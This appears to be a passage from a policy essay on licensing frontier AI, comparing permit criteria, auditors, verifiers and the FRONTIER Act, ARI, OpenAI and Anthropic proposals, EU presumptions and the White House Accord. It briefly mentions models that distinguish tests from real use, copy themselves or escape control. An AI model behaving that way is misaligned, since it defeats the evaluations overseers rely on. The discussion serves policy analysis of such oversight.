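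Even one serious violation in 10,000 tasks may be too many for a popular product. If users give the system 10 million tasks a day, it will commit about 1,000 serious violations daily. By comparison, a country with 100 reactors that each suffered core damage once in 10,000 years would have one such accident a century. To show that an AI system commits fewer than one serious violation in 10 million tasks, the tester would need to run about 30 million tasks without a violation. The agency would therefore have to rely on monitoring after release for much of its protection.

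Rewriting the factor also forces the drafters to make decisions that the original wording let them avoid, such as whether the tester must fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its safeguards before running the tasks. It is surely "plausible" that a user will do this. If the tester has to do it too, hardly any open-weight model will pass, but if she doesn't, the agency will license models on the basis of safeguards that users can remove. Under the original wording, an official could decide this separately for each model. The table doesn't mention fine-tuning, so its drafters would still have to choose.

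### What is lost

The original phrase is about whether a system reliably does what its developers intend, while the new version covers only whether it avoids certain actions during certain tasks. A system could pass because its developer trained it to avoid exactly those actions, and still do something equally harmful that nobody listed.

Other kinds of evidence no longer count towards a permit. Suppose a developer studies its model's internal workings and shows that the model doesn't distinguish between tests and real use. An official could give this a lot of weight under the original wording, and she might be right to. Under the new wording, the developer gets the same result as a rival that doesn't know why its system behaves well.

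An official also can't overlook a harmless failure. If a system copies itself once because a badly written task seems to require it, the system fails, however convincing the explanation. The agency could add an exception for faulty tasks, but then somebody would have to judge which tasks were faulty. The terms "conceals", "misled" and "vetted" are already somewhat vague, although officials could clear up much of the vagueness with worked examples.

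The exception that lets an official refuse a system despite a clean result is meant to leave some room for her judgement. It will work when she can demonstrate a danger. But if she only thinks the system behaved too well, she will have no evidence to put in writing against the developer's 3,000 clean tasks.

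## Leaving the criteria to standards bodies and auditors

Officials who can't turn "adequately safe" into an exact test can leave that job to a standards body or an auditor. The statute then states an aim, the outside body supplies the test, and the official relies on the result. Lawmakers don't have to settle technical questions they may not understand, and outside specialists can usually change a test faster than Congress can change a law.

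How much leaving the criteria to specialists helps an applicant depends on whether the specialists are standards bodies or auditors. A standards body publishes one test for everybody in advance, which turns an open criterion into a fixed requirement. An auditor examines one applicant at a time. If the statute tells the auditor only to check that safeguards are "sufficient", the auditor has as much discretion as the official would have had, and the developer has to guess the auditor's interpretation instead of the official's.

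### What an auditor's result can do

Suppose an auditor has tested a model's protection against misuse. The law can give his result one of three degrees of force.

| Force of the result | If he approves | If he objects |
|---|---|---|
| It informs | The official may still object | The developer may release the model unless the official stops it |
| It creates a presumption | The official must treat the model as compliant unless she can show that it isn't | The developer may prove compliance in another way |
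| It decides | The developer may release the model | The developer may not release the model |

Europe already leaves decisions on medical devices to outside organisations called notified bodies, most of them private. Manufacturers need a certificate from one of these bodies to sell all but the simplest devices.

A law can also treat an auditor's approval and objection differently. For example, it might make an objection final but let the official review any model the auditor approves.

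### Five American proposals

The Center for AI Policy (2025) followed its 2024 model bill with another, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, in which officials base permits on private audits. Representative Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a proposal in June. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, goes through OpenAI's proposal line by line and contrasts it with Anthropic's. The last of the five is ARI's blueprint for federal regulation.

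| Proposal | Wording that somebody has to fill in | Who fills it in | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 model bill | "Sufficient safeguards" | Private auditors, then a new federal office | No permit |
| FRONTIER Act | "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | Licensed private verifiers | A report to the government, which can stop the model if the danger is imminent |
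| Anthropic | "Unacceptable risks" | Government or private testers | The government may block or reverse the release |
| OpenAI | Residual risks that are "appropriately managed" | The developer, with government tests | The developer may still release the model |
| ARI | "Minimum federal standards that define adequacy" | The regulator | Penalties, and in some cases a halt |

Congress has enacted none of these. The model bill has no force unless a member of Congress takes it up, and the bill number is still blank in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

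### Results that can stop a release

The 2025 model bill exempts narrow systems and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. Anyone else needs an independent auditor to certify that "sufficient safeguards exist to prevent catastrophic outcomes". A new Frontier AI Administration then reviews the audit and can demand more safeguards before it issues a deployment permit.

An auditor's objection therefore blocks the application, at least until the developer fixes the problem or finds a more lenient auditor. Approval only gets the application to an official, who may interpret "sufficient" differently, so the developer has to satisfy two open criteria instead of one. In return, the developer gets a second opinion before the official sees the application, and the official can start from the auditor's evidence. But nobody could get a certificate until auditors were ready, so the permit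 requirement would work as a ban unless the law included a transitional arrangement.

Anthropic's proposal leaves more to the government. As Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails the tests in Amodei's four areas of risk. The testers would largely define "unacceptable", because they would choose the questions and decide what counts as failing. Congress would still have to say when the tests begin and what developers may release before then.

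ARI's blueprint gives only government officials and the courts the power to stop a model. But ARI also wants every developer's safety framework, the document describing how the company manages risk, to include conditions for stopping. If someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. By raising such disputes, examiners could delay a release for much longer than the 72 hours that ARI allows for an emergency order without going to court. A statute based on the blueprint would need a deadline for settling them.

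### Results that mostly inform

OpenAI would require an evaluation before release, but CAISI, the government's testing centre, couldn't block the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a result. The developer would have to "explain why any residual risks are appropriately managed", so it would largely decide for itself what counts as appropriate.

Khan points out that this arrangement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with new releases. OpenAI's backstop is liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption for developers that follow the rules. Liability could matter a good deal, since a company that had ignored a bad result would struggle to defend itself in court. It helps less with a catastrophe whose damages exceed what any company could pay.

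The FRONTIER Act's verification duty applies to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each must hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safety work, including for models it uses only internally. A June draft would have required this of "every large frontier developer", according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

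The verifier has to judge whether, with the developer's precautions in place, a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

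On a simple reading, a model with expected benefits B passes if

B > p × H

where p is the chance of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do. Suppose a model promises $50 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If p is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. If p is 10%, the expected harm is $100 billion and it fails. No existing test can measure p with any precision, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree by that much. The formula also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. With benefits of $200 billion, the model would pass even with a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, which few supporters of AI permits would accept.

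Each verifier chooses its own benchmarks and methods and describes them in a plan when it applies for a licence. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, must find "every element" of the plan adequate. Verifiers, rather than developers, then have to guess what an official will accept. Developers could still benefit, because they could ask several verifiers about their methods before hiring one. They would learn more this way than from an unweighted rubric, but they could also use the answers to find the easiest verifier.

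When the duty to hire a verifier begins depends on how quickly verifiers appear, and if none qualified, it would never begin. If the Act became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June, and developers would need published safety frameworks and annual compliance audits from the start of 2028. If the first verifier with room for clients got its licence at the end of 2027, developers could wait until the end of 2028 to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until mid-2029.

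A bad report has surprisingly little direct effect. The developer gets 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier gets another seven to give an opinion on it. The government receives the report and the verifier's opinion, and the public gets a redacted version of the report. The bill has fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file reports, but it doesn't list ignoring the verifier's advice as a violation. (The Under Secretary's regulations could perhaps make some fixes mandatory.)

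If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and he can suspend the model. In his order, he must describe the source of the danger and what would end the suspension. By contrast, Howard Lutnick didn't explain in his June 2026 letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 why the restrictions were necessary. The developer of a suspended model can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must share the information he relied on and justify the order.

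These protections might not have helped Anthropic much in June. The Secretary has 30 days to decide after a developer asks for a hearing, and courts can hear only constitutional claims until he issues a final order. An 18-day suspension like the one in June could end before anyone reviewed it. The bill also makes this procedure the government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who wanted to use export controls again could give another reason, such as access by foreign spies.

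Some companies worry more about the access that verifiers would get. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits in the June draft could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill lets developers impose security rules on verifiers and black out parts of the public report. Verifiers must disclose any serious limits on their access, which should discourage developers from using the security rules as an excuse to restrict it.

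### Tests and assessors that don't exist yet

Khan's main objection to OpenAI's blueprint applies to most forms of delegation. She argues that the blueprint's most important duties depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet, so it compresses several years of work into single sentences. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it will assess.

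The blueprint also never defines "severe risk", although the duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. As a warning, Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of the incidents companies have to report four years after Congress passed it.

Her objection is weaker for cyber capabilities, which CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already test, although evaluators haven't agreed on a common method. It is much stronger for loss of control, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Auditors can't reliably certify that a model will stay under control if nobody knows how to check, even if a statute requires them to.

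The lack of tests is most harmful if the old rules end before the new ones work. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety. Khan fears that Congress could override California's law, which is already in force, long before the federal system is ready.

The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, because its ban on state rules has no delayed start, while developers wouldn't need a safety framework for a year or a verifier for even longer. The ban covers "new substantive obligations", so it might not apply to laws that states have already passed. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the ban targets. Congress could close the gap by delaying the ban until the federal duties apply.

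ARI's blueprint handles the transition better. Complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal one covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. Government examiners would test every covered developer from the outset, so oversight would not depend on private verifiers appearing. Later, once the government had certified that an area of risk had enough good verifiers, a developer would face two examinations in that area, one by the government and one by a verifier of its choice. Eventually two verifiers would do most of the examining, and the government would assign one of them.

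ARI also delegates only part of the judgement. Private verifiers could check whether a developer follows its safety framework, which is mostly a factual question, but the government would always decide whether the framework is good enough. The regulator would update its minimum requirements on a fixed cycle and could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. Developers would therefore know the current minimum, but later updates could make it stricter.

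The difficulty is finding enough examiners. ARI expects that the government can keep the necessary expertise, but that it probably can't examine every developer continuously as their number grows. For now, Khan counts only about five frontier developers in the US, and she thinks government assessments could be faster and more independent than those by a new private industry.

### The European presumption

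The best-known presumption of compliance is in EU product law, which has used one since the 1980s. The law states broad requirements, and European standards bodies write technical standards with specific tests and measurements. Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which follows the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer may meet the requirements another way, but then it has to prove that its product complies. Authorities can still act against a dangerous product even if it follows the standard.

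The EU's AI Act extends this method to AI. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Once a listed technical standard exists, developers who follow it will be presumed to do so. Until then, they can show that they comply by using a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is far more detailed than the Act, but each company still decides the central question, how much risk to accept, and has to justify its choice.

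A complete technical standard would give developers more certainty than a US verifier could, because they would know before training what would satisfy the authorities. But it would be slow to write. In 2023 the European Commission asked standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Companies also employ many of the engineers who write standards, so a company can influence the standard it will later have to meet.

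A US permit law could borrow the presumption and reduce these risks by having the agency approve each technical standard and set an expiry date. ARI rejects a different presumption, because it doesn't want passing an examination to give a developer any protection from liability. The two positions are compatible, because an official could be required to accept that a developer had met the permit criteria while a jury remained free to find it negligent.

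### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a developer pays a verifier $20 million a year, and there is a 30% chance that the developer will switch to another verifier after a bad report. A bad report then costs the verifier an expected $6 million in fees the following year. Approving the model might carry a 2% chance that the model causes serious trouble and the verifier loses a licence worth $100 million, which is an expected loss of only $2 million. A verifier that cared only about money would therefore approve the model.

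The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem. Verifiers would have to report where their money comes from and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A separate annual audit would check whether a developer follows its own framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. But the Act doesn't stop a dissatisfied developer from hiring a different auditor the next year.

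The threat of losing a licence could also make verifiers too cautious. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified fall short, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. A nervous verifier would therefore recommend a fix for every problem it could imagine, and the developer would struggle to tell which fixes mattered.

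ARI would send all fees through a fund that the regulator runs, rotate verifiers and examiners, and restrict moves between verifiers and the developers they examine. The fund would stop a developer from withholding payment, but not from choosing a friendlier verifier. Assigning the verifier addresses the conflict more directly. In the example, the expected cost of a bad report falls from $6 million to zero if the developer has no say in who verifies its work. ARI would assign only one of the two verifiers, but any marked difference between their findings would lead to a review.

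It would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. The cap couldn't be very low in such a small market, because a verifier whose only clients were five frontier developers, all paying the same amount, would get 20% of its revenue from each. ARI therefore adjusts the cap to the size of the market.

The two proposals differ most on whether victims can sue a verifier. The FRONTIER Act protects licensed verifiers from claims over a catastrophe unless they caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might enter a business where one mistake could bring claims of billions of dollars. ARI accepts limited protection while the government examines the same things as the verifiers. It thinks the protection should shrink once public safety depends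 mainly on private verifiers, because a careless one would otherwise risk little more than its licence. ARI's approach seems better, though verifiers would probably need insurance or a cap on damages.

### The White House Accord

None of the five American proposals is in force, but six companies have started to carry out the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026. Each promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the main provisions. The controls have to cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking into other systems.

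The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so weak controls that work as planned would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies could both announce successful audits after very different tests. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared practices, which could reduce this problem over time.

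The White House's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set the first dates. According to the White House statement, which Reuters quotes, each company agreed that by 31 December it would hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. The companies also committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, the target date for the first reviews by their board committees.

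The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the minimum rules for the controls they have to check. They could use the time to help write those rules, but then they would be auditing their own work. The commitments also don't specify what an auditor has to find before a company may release a model, so the audits can only inform that decision.

A company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the Accord "nonbinding". The government could still pressure a company through export controls, and its unpublished framework for reviewing models may require more than the Accord does. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress does, it will need to replace "as intended" with a test that the company didn't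 choose.
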